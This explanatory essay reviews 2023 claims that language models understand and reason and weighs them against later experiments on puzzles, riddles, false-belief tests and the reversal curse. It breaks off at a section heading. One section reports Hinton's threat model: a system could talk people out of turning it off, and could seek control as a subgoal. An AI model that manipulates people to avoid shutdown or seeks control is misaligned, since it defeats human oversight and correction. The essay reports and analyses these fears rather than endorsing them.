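# How the 2023 claims that language models understand and reason held up against later evidence

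## What was claimed in 2023 and how it supported the alarm

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and is usually trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI released a chatbot built on one, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the following months, several well-known researchers said that such systems already understood language and could do some reasoning, and gave this as a reason to fear their successors. The most prominent was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. He left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the company's business, according to Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*.

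Other researchers replied that the systems imitated the form of language without grasping what it was about. The field's leading researchers were divided. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton, but in 2023 only Bengio joined him in alarm. The disagreement predated GPT-4. A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural-language processing whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that 51% of the 480 respondents agreed and 49% disagreed. In July 2026, *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) still described the debate between "genuine understanding"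 and "pattern matching" as an impasse. However, experiments can settle many of the narrower claims if researchers first separate them.

### From predicting words to understanding them

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network then uses a sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every token that might come next. In training, it receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over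 an enormous body of text. Nobody enters grammar or facts by hand. To write, the model picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

OpenAI then trained its chatbots further on sample instructions and on human raters' judgements of their answers. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this kind of training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge, so the finished product no longer simply predicts internet text. In 2023, however, the public argument was mostly about prediction.

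Critics called these systems "glorified autocomplete". Hinton responded to the phrase in Joshua Rothman's profile of him (*The New Yorker*, 13 November 2023), which Scanlan reprinted with annotations. He argued that being really good at predicting the next word requires understanding what someone is saying, so training a system to predict really well means "forcing it to understand". He accepted that the result is autocomplete but denied that this makes it shallow. In his view, a model that has analysed enough human writing learns how the world works and can then do more than produce text.

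Geoffrey Hinton had been testing the systems himself. He had once replied to an interview request that "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the network was addictive, like the drug OxyContin, which astonished him. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023, he gave GPT-4 a puzzle about painting a house and treated its answer as another demonstration of understanding.

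The argument is persuasive for some kinds of text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a former student of Hinton's, illustrated it in 2023 with a detective novel that stops as the detective is about to name the culprit. The next word is a name, and a program has to connect the clues to predict it, because counts of how often words follow one another are not enough. Even in ordinary conversation, a program must keep track of who did what to whom, or it will get its pronouns wrong.

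Hinton's argument depends on the words "the only way". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the inference false in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, where he annotated the CBS transcript with his replies. He argued that someone with a big enough database of Ancient Greek could find the most similar sentence and copy what came after it without knowing any Greek. This reply falls a bit short, because Marcus claimed only that such a method does a half-decent job, whereas Hinton was talking about very accurate prediction, and because Marcus conceded that language models do more than look things up.

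The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a different objection in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023). He wrote that he gets through many research meetings by free association. A problem reminds him of something, he says it, and it often helps. Now and then he has to stop and reason step by step, and that feels like a different activity. Shallow processing can therefore produce useful, fluent output even in a person. One of his readers reversed Hinton's argument, starting from the premise that ChatGPT does not understand and concluding from its skill at autocomplete that the task can be done well without understanding.

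Argument alone cannot settle this dispute, because the training objective fixes what a network must achieve but not how it does so. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes this point and describes a relevant experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues. They trained a small network on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the researchers could identify the general procedure it now used. This happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which favours simple solutions.

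Training a network to predict can therefore move it from recall to a method, at least on a toy problem and under the right conditions, but "forcing" is too strong a word for this. Beckmann and Queloz also cite evidence that large models keep memorised passages and crude rules of thumb alongside better methods, so whether a single model uses recall or a method would vary by task.

### Four premises

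Hinton's interviews of 2023 contain four claims that need separate tests.

1. Training a system to predict text very accurately produces understanding.
2. GPT-4 already understood, and did simple reasoning. Hinton told the BBC in May that GPT-4 reasoned less well than a person but "does already do simple reasoning", as Taylor reported. In October he told CBS that it "definitely understands".
3. The reasoning would improve fast. In May he expected it to get better "quite fast". In October he said that in five years it "may well be able to reason better than us", which puts the date at October 2028.
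4. Understanding would enable such systems to manipulate people, and they might come to seek control.

The fourth premise turned an opinion about language models into a cause for alarm. When the CBS interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked why people could not just turn off a malevolent system, Hinton answered that it would talk them out of it, having learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. To explain why a system might seek control, he told *The New Yorker* that an effective system needs the ability to set itself subgoals, and that one subgoal, to "get more control", helps with almost any goal. He said nobody knew how to keep a system from ever wanting that.

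At the end of the CBS interview, he linked his concern to the systems' ability to understand. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* quotes him as saying, "because they understand, we need to think hard about what's going to happen next". He presented a takeover as possible rather than certain, and said he saw no path that guaranteed safety. His argument did not depend on AI being conscious, since he thought the systems of the day probably had little self-awareness.

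He also worried because the hardware lets many copies of one model learn different things and immediately share what they learn, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out. He said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet held far more general knowledge than any person. He inferred that they might have a better way of learning. Marcus objected that the two kinds of connection are too different to compare, and that much of what the chatbots "know" is wrong.

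Some of these premises can be true without the others. Marcus agreed with Hinton that these systems could manipulate people but denied that they understood what they wrote. He argued that a system can influence someone without understanding Machiavelli if it reproduces the right parts of his writing. The argument about subgoals likewise depends on whether a system has goals and acts on them, and depends little on whether it understands language. Much of the danger could therefore remain even if GPT-4 understood nothing, and proof that it understood everything would not establish that it, or any system built like it, would try to take control.

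### Others who shared the alarm

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been a severe critic of earlier language models. In an interview that appeared in June 2023, he said that their progress had overturned his beliefs and terrified him. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, but now he could not say whether they would take five years or twenty. He claimed less than Hinton about the systems of the time. He thought they still made too many mistakes to be called more intelligent than people. He also had no theory of why they worked, and it puzzled him that a network whose signals run in only one direction could produce anything like deep thinking.

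Bengio was more guarded still. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that ChatGPT had for the most part mastered language and could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning". He saw progress in GPT-4 on "system 2", the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought, but believed that a gap remained, which he had been trying to close in his own research. The pace of progress changed his mind about when human-level AI would arrive. He had expected it to take decades to centuries and now gave it 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had also concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. His alarm therefore depends on the forecast of fast improvement, and hardly on whether GPT-4 understood anything.

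Sutskever's detective novel example supports only the claim that good prediction requires understanding, not any claim about how much understanding existing models had. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", based on their trials of an early version of GPT-4. They judged the model an early, incomplete form of a generally intelligent system, but they acknowledged that it could not plan ahead, which is a major limitation when judging whether it reasons.

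### What the sceptics said

The sceptics disagreed with Hinton for different reasons, and some of their claims are easier to test than others.

Marcus based his case on the errors of 2023 chatbots. They generated false statements, such as that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks and that a vote had made Liz Cheney Speaker of the House. They could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name. Marcus would not credit a system with understanding while it failed so often at such basic tasks. He called the output unreliable mimicry, denied that machines more intelligent than people were close, and said the systems could not check their statements even against their own data. He also reminded Hinton that in 2016 Hinton had called it obvious that medical schools should stop training radiologists, and that seven years later machines had not replaced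 any.

The linguist Emily Bender made a claim about what is possible in principle. She and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text has access only to the form of language, and that meaning lies in the relation between that form and something outside it. The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, became the slogan for this view, although Lin notes that the paper was a much broader critique of large models, their data and the harms they could do. If Bender is right, no amount of text or computing power will teach such a system meaning. Her position is hard to refute by pointing to a model's performance, since she can attribute any right answer to form.

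LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, thought text was the wrong source for machines to learn from. In 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning had written that systems trained on language alone were "doomed to a shallow understanding" and would never approximate human intelligence. He told *The New Yorker* that a teenager learns to drive in twenty hours and any cat can jump across furniture, but that no AI system came close to either, except for over-engineered self-driving cars. He expected physical intuition to be the big challenge of the next decade. He also rejected the idea that intelligence would make machines dangerous, saying that a desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence and that designers would find it relatively easy to give machines objectives in line with ours.

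Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in *The New York Times* in March 2023 that language models can describe and predict but cannot explain, because they have no sense of what is impossible. On this account, a model would learn English no more easily than a language no child could acquire, which experimenters can test. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made the most directly testable claim. He argued that language models retrieve something resembling plans they have seen instead of planning, so their success should drop when someone disguises a familiar problem. He also held that a separate program should check whatever they propose.

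### Three senses of "understanding"

Much of this dispute continued because people used "understanding" to mean several things. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) observes that even Mitchell and Krakauer, whose review is the usual starting point, do not define the word. They ask whether it is a category error to talk of understanding in a language model, whether the models build something like the concepts that people use, and whether statistical correlations on a vast scale might serve the same purpose without such concepts. The last two questions each lead to something measurable, and the sceptics' complaints about erratic answers suggest another thing to measure, which gives three senses of the word.

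In the performance sense, understanding means answering new questions correctly. Hinton's joke and painting puzzle are evidence of it to the extent that they were new.

Understanding as mechanism means having internal states that represent the things being discussed and cause the answer. Testing for it requires interpretability, the study of what computations inside a network produce its output. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested for a state representing the Golden Gate Bridge. They found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the input mentioned the bridge, in several languages, or showed a picture of it, and that reached full strength only for that bridge. To test whether the pattern affected the model's answers or was only a by-product, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked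 about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the bridge. An intervention that changes the output as predicted shows that the state helps cause the output.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three grades of such understanding. In the first, a model has a concept, like the one for the bridge. In the second, it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of a changing situation. In the third, it replaces memorised cases with the rule that generates them, as the network that learned clock addition did.

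Understanding as consistency means being able to use a piece of knowledge whenever it is relevant, however someone phrases the question. Marcus's example of Tom Cruise's mother concerns this sense. The model could name Cruise's mother, which might count as performance, but when given her name, it could not name her son.

A system can have understanding in one of these senses and lack it in another. If a model contains both a sound mechanism and a simple rule of thumb, its answers may depend on which one the wording of a question triggers. Hinton switched senses without saying so when he concluded from good answers that the model had learned how the world works, which is a claim about mechanism. Marcus concluded from inconsistency that models had no understanding "in any remotely deep sense", which does not follow either.

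Some of what people mean by "understanding" lies outside all three. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which a model can use correctly without ever having felt one. No test of a model's answers or circuits will satisfy someone who thinks understanding the word requires having felt a tickle.

### Contamination and perturbed problems

A language model's correct answer is evidence of understanding only if the question is new to it, which is hard to guarantee. Developers train these models on text from across the internet, including published exams, puzzles and psychological tests, often with the answers. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated score may measure memory rather than understanding. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics raised this objection when GPT-4 matched human scores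 on classic tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs.

One remedy is to write new questions. Another is to alter the wording, numbers or conditions of a known problem, producing a "perturbed problem". A system should cope with the change if it is solving the problem, but will tend to give the old answer if it is relying on recall.

Altering a test can also expose shortcuts other than memorised answers. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, a Google language model that predates ChatGPT, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gave an argument and asked the model to choose which of two statements fitted it. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. Researchers then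 noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right choice. When they rebuilt the test so that these cues no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing.

Mitchell and Krakauer feared that for much bigger models, any test might contain correlations too subtle for people to notice. This is a reasonable worry about any one benchmark, but if it were used to dismiss every success, no test result could count against scepticism. That is one reason to study the models' internal workings as well.

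Failure on an altered problem also needs careful interpretation, because the change may make the problem harder, introduce an ambiguity, or require other knowledge. Keller and Eisenmann cite work in which models that had failed on altered stories succeeded on many of them once the experimenters stated a physical fact that the story had left out. The best studies therefore give people the same altered problems and measure how much the alteration lowers their performance.

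### How to judge claims made in 2023

The second premise depends on what GPT-4 could do in the versions people were using when Hinton spoke, so a model's success in 2026 does not show that GPT-4 understood in 2023. The third premise is a forecast about GPT-4's successors, so it has to be tested on later models, preferably stronger ones, and GPT-4's own failures do not refute it. The same distinction applies to sceptics' claims. If a current model correctly answers a question about the weight of feathers, that does not make Marcus wrong about the chatbots of 2023, but it is evidence against the claim that such errors would persist as long as the method did.

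The word "never" makes LeCun and Browning's claim the riskiest in the debate, because one clear counterexample would refute it. That counterexample would have to be a system trained on language alone. Many of the strongest later models also take in images or sound, and developers train some of them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. A success by one of these models would not refute the literal claim, though it might make the claim matter less.

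The system being tested may also include more than a language model. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Such a result shows what the model and databases can do together. This is relevant to the danger, since people deploy such combinations, but it is little evidence of what the model understood unaided.

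Some of the forecasts are not yet due. Hinton's five years end in October 2028, and Bengio's range runs from 2028 to 2043.

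## Single puzzles: the painted rooms, Sally's sisters and false-belief stories

Much of the public evidence about GPT-4's understanding came from people typing in a single puzzle once and reporting the answer. Hinton did this in 2023, when he praised GPT-4, and again in 2025, when it got a puzzle wrong. Other researchers have since given models the same kinds of puzzle many times, with small changes, and found that one answer can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

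### The painted rooms

In Hinton's puzzle, some rooms of a house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years' time. Only the blue rooms need painting, because the yellow ones will have faded to white by then. To work this out, a solver has to know what fading is, compare the time it takes with the deadline, and see that the yellow rooms can be left alone even though they aren't white yet.

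Hinton described GPT-4's first answer at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference in May 2023. According to Coconote's transcript, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, the answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow. He said this was not the natural solution but it worked, since the new yellow paint would also fade in time. He called it impressive common sense, of a kind that had been very hard to get from symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write the rules by hand. He put GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of "like 80 or 90".

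In October he typed the puzzle in again for *60 Minutes*. This time GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, according to the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023). GPT-4 added that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources, and that the colour might be off when the yellow faded. "I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said. The remark about colour is doubtful because white paint would hide the yellow, although GPT-4's point may have been that the new white would not match the faded one.

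This puzzle is hard to get badly wrong, because an owner who forgot about the fading and painted every blue and yellow room white would still have a white house in two years. Only seeing that the yellow rooms need no work takes much thought, and GPT-4's October answer included that step. The odder answer from May might be the better evidence, because a program that merely linked "wants white" to "paint it white" would not have produced it. Hinton devised the puzzle himself, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned the answer in training.

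The two answers are therefore evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could never combine facts about paint and time in a new question, but they do not show how often it could. Hinton reported two attempts, five months apart and with slightly different wording, and got different solutions. His IQ figure was only an impression, since a real IQ score compares a person's answers to many varied questions with those of many other people.

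Marcus accused the programme of confirmation bias for showing a success and ignoring the failures that Yejin Choi, Ernest Davis, Melanie Mitchell, Subbarao Kambhampati and others had demonstrated. He also objected to its other example, a moving story that Google's chatbot Bard wrote from the words "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." Those words are a famous very short story with about 21 million Google hits, so Bard had plenty of existing writing to draw on. The painting puzzle was fairer in this respect, but Hinton could have made it a much better test by changing a number. If yellow paint took three years to fade, the yellow rooms would need painting too, and a system that had worked the problem out would change its advice.

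### Sally's sisters

By 2025 Hinton had a puzzle that GPT-4 failed. Sally has three brothers, and each brother has two sisters. How many sisters does Sally have? The answer is one, because the brothers all share the same two sisters and Sally is one of them. GPT-4 answered two. Hinton said he was surprised that it still got this wrong, and called it a not very good expert at everything. He suspected that GPT-5 would get it right.

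Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025) covered this CBS interview and gave the correct answer as "one, Sally herself". The number is right, but the explanation is wrong because it makes Sally her own sister. Anyone marking only the number would have missed the mistake, and the same can happen when researchers mark a language model's answers.

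The article added that social media users had found that the newer OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 solved the riddle. In the same month, however, the NeuroAI Lab at the University of California, San Francisco put it to the voice version of GPT-4o. In the transcript in the lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (2025), the model answered that Sally had two sisters, although its explanation contained the right answer of one. It said that Sally was one of her brothers' two sisters, so there must be one more besides her. Both reports can be true because the voice and text models are different products, but neither report gives a success rate.

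Retesting only the questions that a model once failed also exaggerates progress, because it misses any that the model used to get right and now gets wrong. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) gives an example from GPT-4's predecessor. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Over the same period, its overall success rate rose from 45% of 157 prompts to 50% of 80.

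### Alice's brother

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reported a more careful experiment on family puzzles. It used the template "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters" and asked, "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" If all the children share the same parents, the brother's sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1. Sally's puzzle instead gives the number of sisters each brother has and asks how many Sally has, so the solver subtracts one. The tempting mistake in both puzzles is to repeat a number from the question.

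The researchers wrote four versions, in which Alice had 3 brothers and 6 sisters (the right answer is 7), 4 brothers and 2 sisters (3), 1 brother and 4 sisters (5), or 4 brothers and 1 sister (2). They ran each version at least 30 times on each model with each of three sets of instructions. In one set they asked for only the answer, and in another they told the model to think carefully and double-check.

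Most models gave the right answer less than a fifth of the time, and some never did. GPT-4o did best with 65%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 43%. The researchers estimated that guessing a small number would succeed about 10% of the time.

These averages leave out how much GPT-4's accuracy depended on the numbers in the question. Under all three sets of instructions, the June 2023 GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but wrong nearly every time when she had four sisters and one brother. Someone who tried only the first version of the question would have concluded, like Hinton, that GPT-4 understood it, while someone who tried only the second would have sided with Marcus. Asking the second version repeatedly and taking the most common answer would not have helped, because models usually answered four to it.

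The researchers also asked other questions about the same family, to find out which step caused the trouble.

| Question | Correct answer | Typical success rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 | Below 20% for most models |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Close to 100% |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Close to 100% |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Close to 100% |

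The last question is the most informative because it needs the same sum as the first. Models that scored zero on the original could answer it, so they could read the sentence, tell that Alice was a girl and add one. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the failure to the change of viewpoint, since the solver must stop treating Alice as the person who has sisters and count her as one of her brother's. This fits the table but does not explain why GPT-4 succeeded with one set of numbers and failed with another, since a model that could not change viewpoint at all should have failed on both. More likely, GPT-4 could sometimes carry out the right procedure but often took the shortcut of repeating the number of sisters.

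Nezhurina and colleagues did not conclude that the models lacked reasoning. When the better models answered correctly, the text before the answer usually contained a correct argument. The researchers objected that irrelevant details disrupted this reasoning too easily. Adding the words "Alice is female", which the pronoun "she" had already made clear, raised the average score, but large differences between versions of the puzzle remained. A confident explanation did not reliably indicate a right answer. Cohere's Command R+ gave irrelevant remarks about non-binary gender to support some of its wrong answers. When the researchers asked models to look for mistakes, the models readily agreed but mostly failed to find them.

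### Later models and the published question

Publishing a puzzle makes it less useful as a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, shortly after the first version of the Alice paper, and got three of the four versions right every time. The researchers then tried a similar puzzle that they had not yet published, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers. Alice has seven brothers, because Bob counts too. Claude's success rate dropped sharply and again varied with the numbers used in the puzzle.

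They suspected that its training had included questions like the original, but could not confirm this. To see whether such training could produce the same pattern, they fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the Alice question. Its success rate rose from about zero to nearly 100% on most versions of the original, but it still did badly on the question about Alice and Bob. It may have learned little more than to add one to the number of sisters. So a newer model that solves a famous puzzle like this one may have become better at family relations, or only at that puzzle.

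Some of the improvement since then is real. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, almost always solved the original puzzle, the question about Alice and Bob, and a much harder one about cousins. It became unreliable only on a more tangled puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, where its success rate was below 60% for one choice of number and above 80% for another.

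*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for smaller models trained on the written reasoning of stronger ones. They did far better on Alice problems than earlier models many times their size, but their scores still varied a lot when the numbers changed in a version about male and female friends. These results support Hinton's expectation of rapid improvement, but also show that the weakness persisted even as average scores rose.

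### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, tested more recent models for the same tendency to answer a familiar question instead of the one asked. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the story makes sense without a special explanation.

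Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly compared with 50.5% of the real ones. Nearly all of the models' errors on altered riddles came from a clever reinterpretation that the question did not need.

The researchers tested directly for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and the models that had memorised more riddles also solved more of them. Stronger memorisation of a riddle made the models more likely to solve it and more likely to fail its altered version.

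The comparison with people needs care. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so on the real riddles people had to find the trick, while the models had often memorized it. Some of the altered questions are also strange, since "How is this possible?" suggests that there is something to explain, and a helpful reader might look for it. People saw the same wording, though, and mostly answered correctly.

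A larger limitation is that none of the nine models used its extended reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. That mode is the one most likely to help, so the results only show what these models do when they answer more or less at once. The models also differed a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of all the questions correctly and usually recognised when a puzzle no longer contained the trick.

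### What someone else believes

Psychologists have a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In one version, a closed bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A girl who has never looked inside reads the label, and the child being tested has to say what the girl thinks is in the bag. The right answer is chocolate, even though the child knows it is popcorn. The ability to work out what others believe, want or feel is called theory of mind, and it would help an AI system carry out the kind of manipulation Hinton feared.

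In 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that recent language models solved stories of this kind and older ones did not. He argued that theory of mind might have emerged in the models as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied the same year by making small changes to the stories. For example, he made the bag transparent so that the girl could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, the model he tested, still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. It gave the answer that fit the original story, as later models did with the cowboy.

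Neither result settles what GPT-4 could do. Kosinski later made his test stricter by requiring a model to get matched stories right as well, including ones in which the person has seen the contents, and GPT-4 still passed most of the tasks. A model may also fail the transparent-bag story because it is missing a physical fact, as in the altered stories that Keller and Eisenmann discuss. It can apply the rule that people believe what they see and still fail to connect "transparent" with being able to see inside.

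In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models and people on a broader set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did poorly at recognising a faux pas, a remark that the speaker doesn't realise will hurt someone. Further questions suggested that GPT-4 could often infer what the speaker knew but tended not to commit to an answer. The poor result alone therefore reveals little about GPT-4's underlying knowledge.

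Song, Han and Goodman (2026) reviewed the later work in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They write that even GPT-4 struggled with tasks that are trivial for children, which describes the altered stories better than the standard ones. GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard tests, but small changes can still make them fail. Models also do much worse than people at keeping track of beliefs through a conversation, and they have trouble predicting what a person will do. Someone who has the concept of a false belief should be able to use it to predict, for example, that a girl who wrongly thinks a bag contains chocolate may open it when she wants some.

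### Right definitions, wrong applications

The same gap can appear between explaining an idea and using it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues studied this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that a teacher can test a pupil with a few questions because people misunderstand an idea in a limited number of ways, and well-chosen questions catch most of them. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers those questions correctly but then makes mistakes that no person who answered them correctly would make.

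The researchers chose concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They asked models to define each concept and then to recognise examples of it, produce new ones or edit existing ones. The models nearly always defined the concept correctly but often failed to apply it. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no.

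This is good evidence that a correct definition does not prove understanding in the consistent sense. It is less clear whether the failures are as alien as the name implies. Students also recite definitions they cannot apply, so the measure depends on showing that people who pass the first questions rarely fail the later ones. The later tasks can also be harder for unrelated reasons. Finding a word that rhymes and makes sense in a poem takes more than knowing the rhyme scheme, and a model that processes text as tokens has no direct access to how words sound. The Princeton riddles support one part of the argument, because people and models went wrong in opposite directions on the same questions. If that is common, an exam designed to catch human misunderstandings will miss many of a model's.

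## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

When Marcus replied to Hinton in October 2023, he used a weeks-old example of a chatbot that could not name the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother. Marcus called it embarrassing that such systems still struggled with problems like this, because Hinton had written a classic paper almost forty years earlier on getting neural networks to infer family relationships. The first time Marcus mentioned the example, he got it backwards and said the systems could not work out who Cruise's mother was, which GPT-4 could do.

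The example comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which gave that name to a model's failure to learn "B is A" when its training text contains only "A is B". If understanding means consistency, this is the clearest known failure of it.

### The experiments

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that no model could have seen, so they had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions of them, such as Daphne Barrington, director of a virtual-reality work called "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about these people. The name always came before the description for 30 of them and always after it for another 30. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be stated either way. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

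When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. Descriptions scored lower partly because the researchers required an exact match. The model scored only 0.0% on names and 0.1% on descriptions when the question reversed the order.

A model can store a fact without giving it as its first answer, so the researchers also measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to the correct name after a description and compared it with the probability of a random name from the training set. They tested four model sizes, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. Using more training data, other training settings or Meta's Llama models did not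 help.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. If the instruction gave the question before the answer, the models later answered correctly more than 80% of the time. If it gave the answer first, they were correct less than 7% of the time, probably by chance.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested whether the problem affected real knowledge. GPT-4 was asked to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It got 79% right, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. It was then given each parent's name and asked for a child. Each question was asked ten times, and one correct answer counted as a success, since a parent may have other children. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the parents. The second question covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right, so the fair comparison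 is between 100% and 33%. Comparing 79% with 33%, as people often do, understates the gap.

The celebrity result has several weaknesses. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained. OpenAI may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training were also much better at naming parents than children. And several women may be called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, whereas "Tom Cruise" identifies one famous man. The experiment with invented people avoids these problems, but it used fine-tuning on a small set of artificial sentences. Within days, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li instead trained models from scratch on invented biographies and found the same complete failure.

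### What a training update changes

Suppose a network is trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". It predicts the title after reading the name, so training adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error, which makes the title more probable after the name. If A is the name and B is the description, this raises p(B | A), the probability of B when A comes before it.

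The network also had to predict the name, but at the start of the sentence, before it had seen the title. It never had to predict the name from the title, so raising p(A | B) would not have reduced the penalty.

A language model estimates the probability of text, and "A is B" and "B is A" are different texts, so raising the probability of one need not raise the probability of the other. Bayes' rule, p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B), does imply that if p(B | A) rises and the other terms stay the same, p(A | B) rises too, but this applies to a fact, where A and B have no order. If a library contained "A is B" a thousand times and never "B is A", a model that had learned the library perfectly would give the first sentence a high probability and the second a low one.

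Berglund and colleagues offer a rough explanation. The training update probably changes how the network represents Daphne Barrington, adding information about her work. It would make sense to change the representation of the work as well, but the update is "myopic", because it is computed only to improve the current prediction. Research on model editing is consistent with this explanation. When researchers alter a single fact in a model's weights, the change does not carry over to the reversed question.

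This explains why training doesn't have to produce the reverse, but the failure is still surprising. People often state the same fact in both orders, so a large body of text contains plenty of evidence that "B is A" is more likely to appear once "A is B" has. A better learner would have picked up that regularity and applied it to new facts, while recognizing the exceptions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always give a valid one. For example, a dog is an animal, but an animal need not be a dog. In the main experiment, however, each invented description fitted exactly one person, so the reversed statements were valid and such exceptions don't explain the failure.

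### The same fact in the prompt

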